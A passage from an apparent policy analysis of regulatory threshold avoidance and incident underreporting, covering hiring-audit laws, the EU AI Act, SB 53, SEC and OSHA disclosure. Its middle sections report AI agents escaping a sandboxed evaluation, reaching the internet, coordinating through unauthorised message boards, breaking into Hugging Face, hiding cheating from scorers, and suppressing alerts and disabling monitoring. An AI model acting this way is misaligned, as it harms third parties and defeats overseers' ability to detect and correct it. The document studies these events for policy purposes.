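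The numbers had grown only modestly a year later. After hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report, although an industry report found that more than 98% use applicant-tracking software. Much of that software probably doesn't rank or reject applicants, so the gap between the two percentages overstates avoidance by an unknown amount.

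Enforcement did little to reduce the uncertainty. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. It had reviewed 32 posted bias audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Both reviews began with posted audits, so neither could catch an employer that had wrongly decided the law didn't apply. The department has since agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, which could test an employer's claim that a human makes the decision.

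Some employers avoided the law by changing how they hire. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses AI hiring tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes others that stopped using them even though the law was not being enforced. This is not misreporting, because nobody receives false information.

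### The exemption in the EU AI Act

European legislators faced the same problem with high-risk AI and required companies to leave more of a trail. The uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring, count as high-risk by default, but Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its system is an exception because it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the system must meet at least one of these conditions:

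- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment on the Annex III list.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means the automated evaluation of personal traits such as performance at work, so software that ranks job applicants could rarely qualify for the exemption, even if a manager reviews the ranking closely. Human review, the usual way to avoid New York's law, would therefore rarely work in Europe. The "preparatory task" condition is looser. A program that summarises files for a benefits officer may meet it and still influence the officer's decision.

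A provider that uses the exemption must write down its assessment before selling the system, give it to national authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration duty. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* reports that the EU's data protection bodies advised against this, arguing that it would undermine accountability. Both Parliament and Council put the duty back, according to the briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

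The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) shortens the form for providers that consider their system not to be high-risk. They no longer have to summarize their reasons or list the countries where the system is available, as the 2024 text required, but they must still state which condition they rely on. A journalist will be able to see that a company has claimed the exemption for "preparatory" software, but only an authority can require it to explain its reasoning.

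The same regulation made the provider's stated purpose more important for AI built into products. A component now counts as a safety component if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Legislators added that a component whose failure would endanger people also counts, whatever its stated purpose.

Under Article 80 of the Act, an authority can fine a provider if it finds that the provider misclassified its system to get around the rules. That motive may be hard to prove when the conditions are so open to interpretation. There is no evidence yet on how providers will behave, because the high-risk rules for Annex III do not start until December 2027.

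### Staying just below a number

A numerical threshold seems harder to fudge than a phrase like "a narrow procedural task". To test whether companies game such thresholds, accounting researchers look for bunching, an unusual cluster of companies just on the favourable side of the line, often with a gap on the other side.

In *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses*, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) divided the annual earnings of American listed companies from 1976 to 1994 by each company's market value and sorted the results into narrow intervals. They found fewer small losses and more small profits than expected. They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies heading for a small loss had managed their earnings to show a profit.

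Suppose that, without manipulation, four neighbouring intervals would hold 400, 460, 520 and 580 of 10,000 companies, with zero between the second and the third. If 150 companies with small losses push themselves over the line, the counts become 400, 310, 670 and 580, and the researcher sees only these. Burgstahler and Dichev's method takes the expected count in an interval to be the average of its two neighbours. For the small-loss interval that is

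(400 + 670) / 2 = 535,

so 225 companies seem to be missing. The standard deviation of that gap is about 23, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the estimate is too high, because the interval on the right already contains the 150 companies that moved. Later researchers, particularly in tax economics, often avoid this by fitting a smooth curve to the intervals further from the line.

Critics accept that the gap exists but dispute its cause. Durtschi and Easton (2005) pointed out that investors value loss-making companies less, so dividing earnings by market value pushes small losses away from zero and can create a gap that no manager intended. Beaver, McNichols and Nelson (2007) attributed part of the gap to income tax, which pulls profits towards zero, and to one-off items, which push losses away from it. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003) found that companies just below zero had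 used the accounting estimates that managers control about as much as companies just above it. Bunching is therefore better evidence that something happens at a threshold than of its cause.

In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) studied an exemption from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act requires listed companies to assess their internal financial controls, but the US securities regulator repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outsiders. Compared with control firms, some of the exempt companies invested less, paid out more cash, reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, released more bad news and reported lower earnings, all of which help keep a company below the threshold. Investing less is lawful, though possibly wasteful. Depressing reported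 earnings is closer to misreporting, specifically underclaiming by companies that would normally want to look successful.

### Computing power and revenue

The American frontier laws set the threshold for a frontier developer at 10^26 training operations, and for a large frontier developer at $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. California has not settled every question about scope, and Singer and colleagues list which companies to cover among the choices the state must make as it implements SB 53.

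A developer can count operations from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the length of the run. If 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second achieve 35% of that speed for 60 days, the total is 9.1 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 threshold. At 40%, it is 1.04 × 10^26, just over. Someone who discovered the number of chips and the dates would still need to know the share achieved to tell whether the law applied.

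The developer can also estimate the number of operations from the model's size and training data, since training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model with one trillion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning it on another two trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^26. Because later fine-tuning counts, a developer could cross the threshold months after releasing a model, and perhaps not notice.

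There are several ways to stay under the computing threshold. The statutory count also covers reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but it doesn't mention computing used to generate synthetic training data, which the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models do count. A developer could therefore use less computing for training and more for producing better data. It could also start from another company's freely available model and argue that only its own additions count, or argue that its model is too specialised to be general-purpose. Dividing the work among several models helps only if none of them crosses the threshold, because a single qualifying model makes the company a frontier developer.

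Few developers have much reason to stay under the threshold merely to escape the paperwork. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run above would cost about $158 million to reach 10^26 operations, and compliance should cost a small fraction of that. Releasing a weaker model would probably lose the company more in sales than it saved on compliance. The companies that Gao, Wu and Zimmerman studied were much smaller, and the duty they avoided was expensive for their size. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a strong model just under the threshold may have been trained efficiently.

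The revenue threshold is probably the more tempting of the two to stay under, because these laws fine only large developers for failing to report an incident. A company near $500 million in revenue could delay a contract from December to January. It could also put part of its business in a joint venture it doesn't control, since the test counts an affiliate's revenue only if the affiliate is under common control. Such steps may be legal.

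A fast-growing company can stay under the revenue threshold for a while because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. Suppose a start-up's monthly revenue rises steadily from $15 million in January to $50 million in December. It can tell investors that its annualised revenue is $600 million, twelve times the December figure. Its revenue for the calendar year is $390 million, so it is not a large developer in the following year, even though it may then take in well over $600 million. Both figures are true, but an investor who heard only the first and a regulator who heard only the second would have very different ideas of the company's size.

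A developer below either threshold doesn't have to file an explanation, but a European provider using Article 6(3) does. Under the EU's own computing threshold, a provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, and if it argues that its model poses no systemic risk, the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. American officials have to notice when a filing is missing, much like the students who searched employers' websites.

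The oldest of these laws has been in force for less than a year, and nobody appears to have documented a developer keeping a training run below 10^26 operations, or its revenue below $500 million, to escape them. Bunching studies are unlikely to settle the question later, because they need thousands of observations and very few companies train models near this size. Even if three developers announced runs of 9 × 10^25 operations, no statistical test could distinguish avoidance from coincidence. Better evidence would have to come from inside a company, such as a training log or an instruction to engineers to stop at 9.5 × 10^25.

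## Deciding whether an event is a reportable incident

OpenAI is well above both American thresholds, so it could not have claimed to fall outside California's frontier law. When its models broke into another company's computers in July 2026, the dispute was over whether the event counted as a critical safety incident. State officials concluded that it did not. They may have been right, but that depends on facts that few people outside OpenAI had at the time.

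### The Hugging Face breach

In early July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) explains that it ran the test without the safeguards that normally stop its public models from carrying out cyberattacks, so that it could see the models' full ability. It kept the models in an isolated environment.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents (copies of a model that work on a task with little supervision) that got stuck on these tasks found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. Some, looking for the answers, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, which received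 about 1,300 records of the agents' work from OpenAI. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message system, and 700 joined the attack.

Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes more than 17,000 recorded actions and unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models. It could tell that an autonomous AI system had run the attack, but it didn't know whose model the system used.

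According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led the company to the agents' activity, and it connected the agents to the break-in the next day. It notified Hugging Face and disclosed its part publicly on 21 July. OpenAI had missed the break-in for about a week. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI and other developers have since disclosed further incidents.

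### Applying the four categories

SB 53's list of critical safety incidents has four categories. Three of them require harm that the breach didn't cause.

The breach injured nobody, so the category for stolen or altered model weights would not have applied even if the agents had copied a frontier model's weights from Hugging Face's servers.

The category for catastrophic harm comes closer to covering the breach, which arguably involved two of the events in the definition of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and a model's escape from its developer's control. But the category also requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. Property includes intangible property, so a big enough theft of data might qualify. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, describes the financial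 harm from the breach as limited.

The loss-of-control category also requires death or bodily injury. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, but most people would probably use the phrase for 700 agents attacking a company that nobody had told them to attack. If the breach had injured anyone, OpenAI would very likely have had to report it.

The remaining category, deception, requires no injury or damage. It applies only when the developer is deceived, the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it, and catastrophic risk is materially increased.

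In July, Arnold and Llerena saw two plausible readings of whether the models' conduct was deceptive. The models had tried to pass their developer's test with stolen information after getting around its restrictions, which looks deceptive, but they may have just used every means available without hiding anything. METR and Redwood later found that agents had tried to conceal their cheating, mostly from the software that scored the test, and had only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that deceiving people was rarely the apparent aim. A lawyer for the state could reply that the scoring software and activity records belonged to OpenAI, so falsifying them deceived the developer whether or not any person was the target.

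Readers also disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking in a closed environment and didn't plan for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, since the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the behaviour in question is deceiving the developer. On the broader reading, a developer would never have to report deception that occurred during a test. Even on the narrower reading, a company could write "detecting deception" into the stated purpose of every test and then argue that the exception covers whatever happens in them.

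Arnold and Llerena think the condition about risk is the hardest to meet. The breach hurt nobody and cost fairly little, far short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars. They add that more capable models generally carry more potential for harm, so greater capability alone can't be enough to meet the condition. But OpenAI itself called the breach "unprecedented" and a "warning shot", and a successful unsupervised attack on a real company is better evidence of danger than a high test score. SB 53 requires the risk to have "increased" but doesn't specify a baseline. The comparison could be with the developer's own earlier estimate, its previous model or other companies' models, and each might give a different answer.

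Because every condition must hold, a company can reasonably conclude that an event is not reportable even when no single condition clearly fails. Suppose that a developer's lawyers put the chance that a court would find deception at 60%, the chance that the evaluation exception doesn't apply at 80%, and the chance that the risk condition is met at 40%. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is

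0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.19.

They are probably not independent, because evidence that a model hid its actions also makes it look more dangerous. The true figure would therefore be somewhat higher, but it could still easily be below one half.

### How the state, lawmakers and OpenAI responded

The news site Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The office later told the site that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Neither remark explains why the deception category did not apply.

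The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the hearing, describes a duty to report incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. KQED summarised the law in much the same way. Both descriptions omit the only category that could have covered the breach, so legislators at the hearing may not have known the category existed.

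The agency's view doesn't settle the matter legally, because the Attorney General enforces SB 53 and a court would make the final decision. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the breach under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the breach if Governor Gavin Newsom had not vetoed it in 2024. SB 1047 listed a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request, among its reportable incidents. But it required the incident to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised a similar objection. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law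 Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry.

Newsom's office answered the criticism by telling Mission Local that legislators had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change. The law requires the Department of Technology to annually review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. The legislature would have to change that definition without an annual review to prompt it. In early September, Wiener and the sponsors of similar legislation in New York and Illinois instead asked the leading companies to agree on a voluntary safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

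OpenAI also asked California for a stricter law that would require monitoring of models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and both that article and *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describe the request as a reversal. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, suggested that smaller competitors might struggle to afford such safeguards. OpenAI could want both better safety and an advantage over those competitors.

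If the state's reading is correct, OpenAI did not misreport anything to California, and the public learned of its role because the company chose to disclose it. But that choice was easier than it would have been a week earlier. Hugging Face had already published an account of the attack, called in forensic specialists and reported it to law enforcement, so OpenAI faced a high risk of exposure if it stayed silent.

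### Facts that only an investigation would reveal

Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the deception category is that it is circular. Regulators need reports to find out whether a model deceived its developer and how dangerous it is, but the duty to report arises only once someone has established both.

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so if the event was reportable, the report was due by 4 August, 15 days after discovery. METR and Redwood published their findings on the agents' deception in late August, more than three weeks after that deadline. OpenAI had the records all along and presumably knew more than it had published, but it was still investigating. Under the 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois will apply from January, a developer in the same position would have had until 23 July.

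The public knew very little on that date. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), published on 24 July, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident and that the company promised a technical report without giving a date. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders would have needed to judge the danger, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions the models had received and how hard it was to stop them.

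It is also unclear when a developer "discovers" an incident of this kind, which starts SB 53's 15-day period. The period could start when the company learns of the event, or only when it learns that the event meets the definition. On the second reading, the period never starts if the developer never checks whether its model was deceptive. New York and Illinois partly close this gap by starting the period when a company has facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, although the company still has to have gathered those facts.

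The incentive not to look for incidents also discourages companies from fully investigating the ones they know about. A thorough inquiry might show that an embarrassing malfunction was a reportable incident, whereas one limited to how the agents got out and how to stop them would leave open whether deception was involved. Choosing the narrower inquiry would be a sensible engineering decision, and it would also let the company avoid a legal duty to report.

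Victims could in principle fill the gap, because the state portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* accepts confidential reports from the public as well as from developers. But on 16 July Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it, so it could not have told the state which developer to question. Arnold and Llerena would replace the test with broader triggers, such as unexpected events or security failures.

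### Materiality as a trigger for cyber incidents

Listed companies face a similar decision under American securities law after a cyberattack. Since December 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required them to disclose a material cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form on which companies announce significant events to investors. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) explain in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that an event such as a bankruptcy triggers the form automatically, while a cyber incident does so only if the company judges it material. The company then has four business days to file, counted from that judgment rather than from the attack, though the SEC requires it to reach the judgment without unreasonable delay.

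When an event's consequences are uncertain, American courts consider both how likely they are and how large they would be. A breach with a 5% chance of leading to $400 million in lawsuits has an expected loss of $20 million. That is probably material to a company that earns $200 million a year, since it is 10% of annual profit, but probably not to one that earns $20 billion, for which it is 0.1%. Strauss and colleagues note that courts and the SEC also consider qualitative factors.

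The example shows why materiality would be a poor trigger for safety reports. The theft harms customers equally in both cases, but the larger company is less likely to have to disclose it. Applied to AI, the test would excuse the richest developers most often. It also wouldn't cover companies without listed shares, which included OpenAI and Anthropic when Strauss and colleagues were writing in October 2025.

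Only a few dozen of the several thousand companies covered by Item 1.05, the SEC's requirement to disclose material cybersecurity incidents, filed under it in its first year, and many of them wrote that the incident was not material or that they did not yet know. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed under the item that hackers linked to the Russian state had read the email of senior executives, and said the attack had not materially affected its operations. UnitedHealth filed in February 2024, soon after an attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare, and wrote that it had not determined that the attack was reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. The attack cost it about $3 billion that year.

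A company has good reasons to file before it is sure that an incident is reportable. Filing early protects it from accusations of delay, and stating that the incident had no material impact makes the news less alarming. But the item became hard for investors to interpret because it mixed serious attacks with ones that the companies themselves considered minor.

In May 2024 Erik Gerding, the SEC official in charge of corporate disclosure, encouraged companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had judged material. They could disclose others under Item 8.01, which is for voluntary announcements. This made Item 1.05 filings more informative, but it also gave companies a less prominent way to disclose an incident before deciding whether it was material. Only the ban on unreasonable delay limits how long they can take to decide.

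The SEC has punished misleading descriptions more readily than wrong classifications. In October 2024 it fined four companies for misleading disclosures about intrusions connected to the 2020 compromise of SolarWinds software. Unisys paid $4 million for describing the risk of a cyberattack as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions in which attackers had taken gigabytes of data. Avaya paid $1 million for disclosing access to a limited number of emails but not to at least 145 files in its cloud storage. Check Point paid $995,000 for describing its intrusion in generic terms, and Mimecast paid $990,000 for playing down what the attackers had taken.

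These cases rested on older rules against misleading investors, because the disclosures predated Item 1.05. None of the companies admitted or denied the findings. Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented, arguing that the SEC was penalising the omission of details that were not material. Regulators can evidently disagree about materiality even with the complete facts and several years of hindsight, so a company that has to decide within days will sometimes make an honest mistake.

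Support for the rule weakened after that. In May 2025 five banking associations petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05, arguing among other things that early disclosure helps criminals. That argument had some basis. In November 2023, before the rule took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of its lawsuit against SolarWinds itself. Item 1.05 was still in force at the end of 2025.

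Strauss and colleagues conclude that the rule "seems to have worked" and recommend a similar item for AI incidents. Their evidence that it worked is thin, since the source they cite is the SEC's own 2023 rule, which predates the first filing. Counts of filings can't show whether the rule worked either, because nobody knows how many material incidents companies decided not to report.

### What withheld cyberattacks cost companies

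Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that companies had disclosed voluntarily with some that companies had withheld and outsiders had later discovered. They measured how far each company's share price moved from what they would otherwise have expected in the month when the news came out.

Companies that disclosed an attack lost about 0.7% of their value, while companies whose withheld attack came to light lost about 3.6%. For a company worth $10 billion, those losses would be $70 million and $360 million.

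The researchers attribute the gap mainly to managers disclosing milder attacks and withholding severe ones. Another explanation is that investors punish concealment itself, because it suggests that managers may be hiding other things. If the whole gap is a punishment for concealment, and fines are ignored, a company gains by disclosing whenever the chance of exposure is above 0.7/3.6, or about 19%. If the gap only reflects severity, a bad attack would have lowered the share price by 3.6% either way, and the company gains by staying silent unless exposure is certain. Share prices alone don't show how much each explanation contributes, but both probably play a part.

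Amir, Levi and Livne also estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors believe there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. Suspicion lowers the share price in advance, so confirming the attack lowers it less. If an attack would take 3% off a company's value and investors think it 40% likely, the price has already fallen by 1.2%, and disclosure takes off the remaining 1.8%. If investors thought it only 5% likely, disclosure would take off 2.85%. OpenAI's disclosure similarly came after Hugging Face had made the attack public, which led many people to wonder whose model was responsible.

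The study can include only those withheld attacks that somebody eventually discovered, so an unknown number of hidden attacks are missing from the data. Outsiders probably notice severe attacks more easily than mild ones, which would exaggerate the difference between the two groups. Some companies may not have known about the attack until an outsider found it, in which case they made an error rather than concealed the attack. The data also come from before Item 1.05, when the SEC had issued only guidance on when to disclose an attack.

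### Grading injuries at work

Workplace injuries are far more common than cyberattacks, so researchers can measure how many go unrecorded. American employers must log an injury if it leads to death, time off work, restricted duties, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid. The employer decides whether an injury meets these criteria, and the difference between one that does and one that doesn't can be very small. Under the rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), closing a cut with stitches is medical treatment, but closing it with adhesive strips is first aid.

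Employers benefit from a low injury count because injury rates can affect which workplaces OSHA inspects and which contractors win bids. For a 2009 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed occupational health practitioners. More than a third reported pressure to provide insufficient treatment so that an injury would stay off the record or look milder. These employers were changing the treatment so that the injury fell below the threshold for recording, rather than misclassifying it afterward. Similarly, an AI developer might describe a test's purpose broadly so that the evaluation exception covers whatever happens.

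To estimate how many injuries are missing, Rosenman and colleagues (2006) matched the federal injury survey, which relies on employers' logs, against four other databases in Michigan, including workers' compensation claims. They then used capture–recapture, a method that ecologists developed to count animals. Suppose that employers' logs contain 400 injuries, compensation claims contain 500, and 250 injuries appear in both. The logs have caught half of the injuries in the claims. If they catch the same share of all injuries, the true total is

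400 × 500 / 250 = 800,

and the logs are missing half of them. Rosenman and colleagues found that the federal survey missed 61% of the work-related injuries and illnesses in the Michigan databases, and up to 68% once they had estimated the cases that every database missed.

The method assumes that the lists are independent. A careful employer probably both logs an injury and helps the worker file a claim, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Mistakes in matching names push the estimate up. John Ruser, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, pointed out in 2008 that some of the gap between such databases comes from differences in coverage and from claims workers file after the survey closes. The 68% therefore includes honest differences in definition as well as misreporting.

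Nobody can do the same calculation for AI incidents yet, because it needs many events and a second list compiled by someone other than the developers.

OSHA has also tried a trigger that requires almost no judgment about how serious an injury is. Since January 2015, most employers have had to report any hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye from a work accident within 24 hours. Employers reported 10,388 severe injuries in the first year, but OSHA estimated in its 2016 evaluation that perhaps half or more of all severe injuries were still going unreported. It thought many smaller employers did not know about the rule.

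## Incidents that go undetected or are only partly reported

A company can give regulators a false picture without stating anything false, either because it didn't look for incidents or because it left out part of what it found. An employer usually hears about an amputation within minutes, but when an AI model misbehaves in an internal test, the only trace may be a few lines in a log that nobody reads, so the developer doesn't know there is an incident to classify.

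### Why a duty to report can discourage looking

A developer has to report only the incidents it knows about, so a reporting law makes finding them more expensive. Suppose that catching an incident early saves a developer $1 million in repairs and removes a 10% chance of a $20 million loss from public exposure. Catching it is then worth $3 million, so a monitoring system that costs $1 million per incident caught is a good investment. If the law requires a report that costs $2.5 million in staff time, legal advice and official scrutiny, catching the incident is worth only $0.5 million, and the same system loses money.

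These figures are invented, and a developer would still want to detect any incident that could ruin it. The effect is strongest for incidents that mostly harm other people, which regulators most need to hear about.

American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the test is demanding. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact was highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that never extends its monitoring to a new kind of test would rarely meet the second condition. Arnold and Llerena describe a related problem. If a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard for the assessment, a company gains by skipping it or doing it badly.

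Companies that collect more data on incidents can also appear more dangerous. Since June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers, under its Standing General Order, to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance or automated driving system was active within 30 seconds of the impact. A company must report such a crash once it has "notice" of it, even from a news article or lawsuit, and even if it hasn't verified the facts. This trigger is broader than those in the state AI laws, but the order doesn't require companies to collect data. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, while other manufacturers depend on customers' complaints, so NHTSA warns against comparing companies' totals. Tesla's cars do send data, but the company still misses many crashes. NHTSA concluded in April 2024 that Tesla received data mostly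 from crashes in which an airbag or similar device had fired, which happens in about 18% of crashes that police record.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of AI incidents depends on how willing people are to observe and report them, how widely the systems are used, and how often harm actually occurs. If one developer has 10 incidents and detects eight, while another has 40 and detects four, the first looks twice as dangerous even though it had a quarter as many incidents.

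In air pollution, behaviour can change when people know that nobody is measuring. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used daily satellite data to study American sites where monitors measure particles only every sixth day, on a calendar that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. Pollution was about 1.6% higher on days when the monitors were off. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. It came mainly from cuts on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and an area risked breaching the federal standard. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some officials helped to time the cuts.

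The difference could arise even if every monitor reading was correct. It is small on average, but public agencies ran those monitors on a fixed calendar. An AI developer decides which of its activities to watch, so it has more room to leave out the awkward ones, though nobody has measured how often that happens.

### What OpenAI's monitors missed

California treats the July breach of Hugging Face as a failure of detection. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

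OpenAI's technical report gives a different sequence. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After the security alert of 19 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

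According to this account, OpenAI's alert exposed the agents, but OpenAI needed the victim's help to connect them to the break-in. No alarm at OpenAI stopped the attack while it was under way in either version.

OpenAI had software that could probably have raised an alarm. Chain-of-thought monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works and flag signs of misconduct. OpenAI ran them on many of its large training runs and on "a significant majority" of its internal coding-agent use, but on none of the evaluations involved in the breach. When it later applied its current monitors to the recorded activity, it concluded that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. It now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation.

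California alleges that OpenAI also failed to carry out the continuous monitoring promised in its safety framework (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). Nothing made public suggests that OpenAI left the evaluations unmonitored to avoid a reporting duty. It may simply have trusted the isolated environment.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that staff had noticed several earlier signs of trouble. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

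| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network and using a software server to move through it | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | Evidence that someone had taken administrator control of that server | OpenAI took it offline and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |

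These signs raise the question of whose knowledge counts as the company's. American courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so a reporting period could start when an on-call engineer learns of an incident at night. The state AI laws leave this unresolved. The events of May and June were probably not reportable, but the same failure to pass information between teams could delay the report of a reportable incident.

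According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits that reviewed the agents' behaviour, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI disclosed the earlier warnings itself, but the outside review didn't cover how its staff had handled them.

Monitoring can also fail because the monitored models interfere with it. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, notes that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A developer in that position might miss an incident despite trying to detect it.

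### More than 80 losses of control

The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The state's press release gives the figure as "at least 80". *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes* (2026), from the local outlet Focal News, reports that OpenAI's public log lists only 28 such events, but does not make clear where the figure of 28 comes from.

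The two numbers may not count the same thing. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) treats a departure from a rule by one agent, or by one coordinated group of agents, as a single incident. By that standard, the attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents could count as one incident. *Deviant Machines* also describes UK AI Security Institute tests in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Someone could honestly report these as 19 events, 10 events or one. Without definitions and a list of incidents, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI left out 50 serious escapes or counted small ones differently.

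The state says it asked for that detail and didn't get it. It served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September, and alleges that the company "failed to substantially comply". According to the complaint, OpenAI handed over public information, its own blog posts, redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and high-level descriptions of selected incidents.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reproduces the company's statement from CNBC. In it, OpenAI points to its technical report, the independent report it commissioned and its notices to affected organisations, and says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and will continue to share information. The statement doesn't address the count or the state's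 description of the subpoena response, and no court has ruled on either.

OpenAI has published a good deal that no law required. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published on 16 September, came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. But a company that reports voluntarily also chooses the examples. A regulator can't learn from six candid reports how many other cases there were, which is what the state says it wants to know.

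### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

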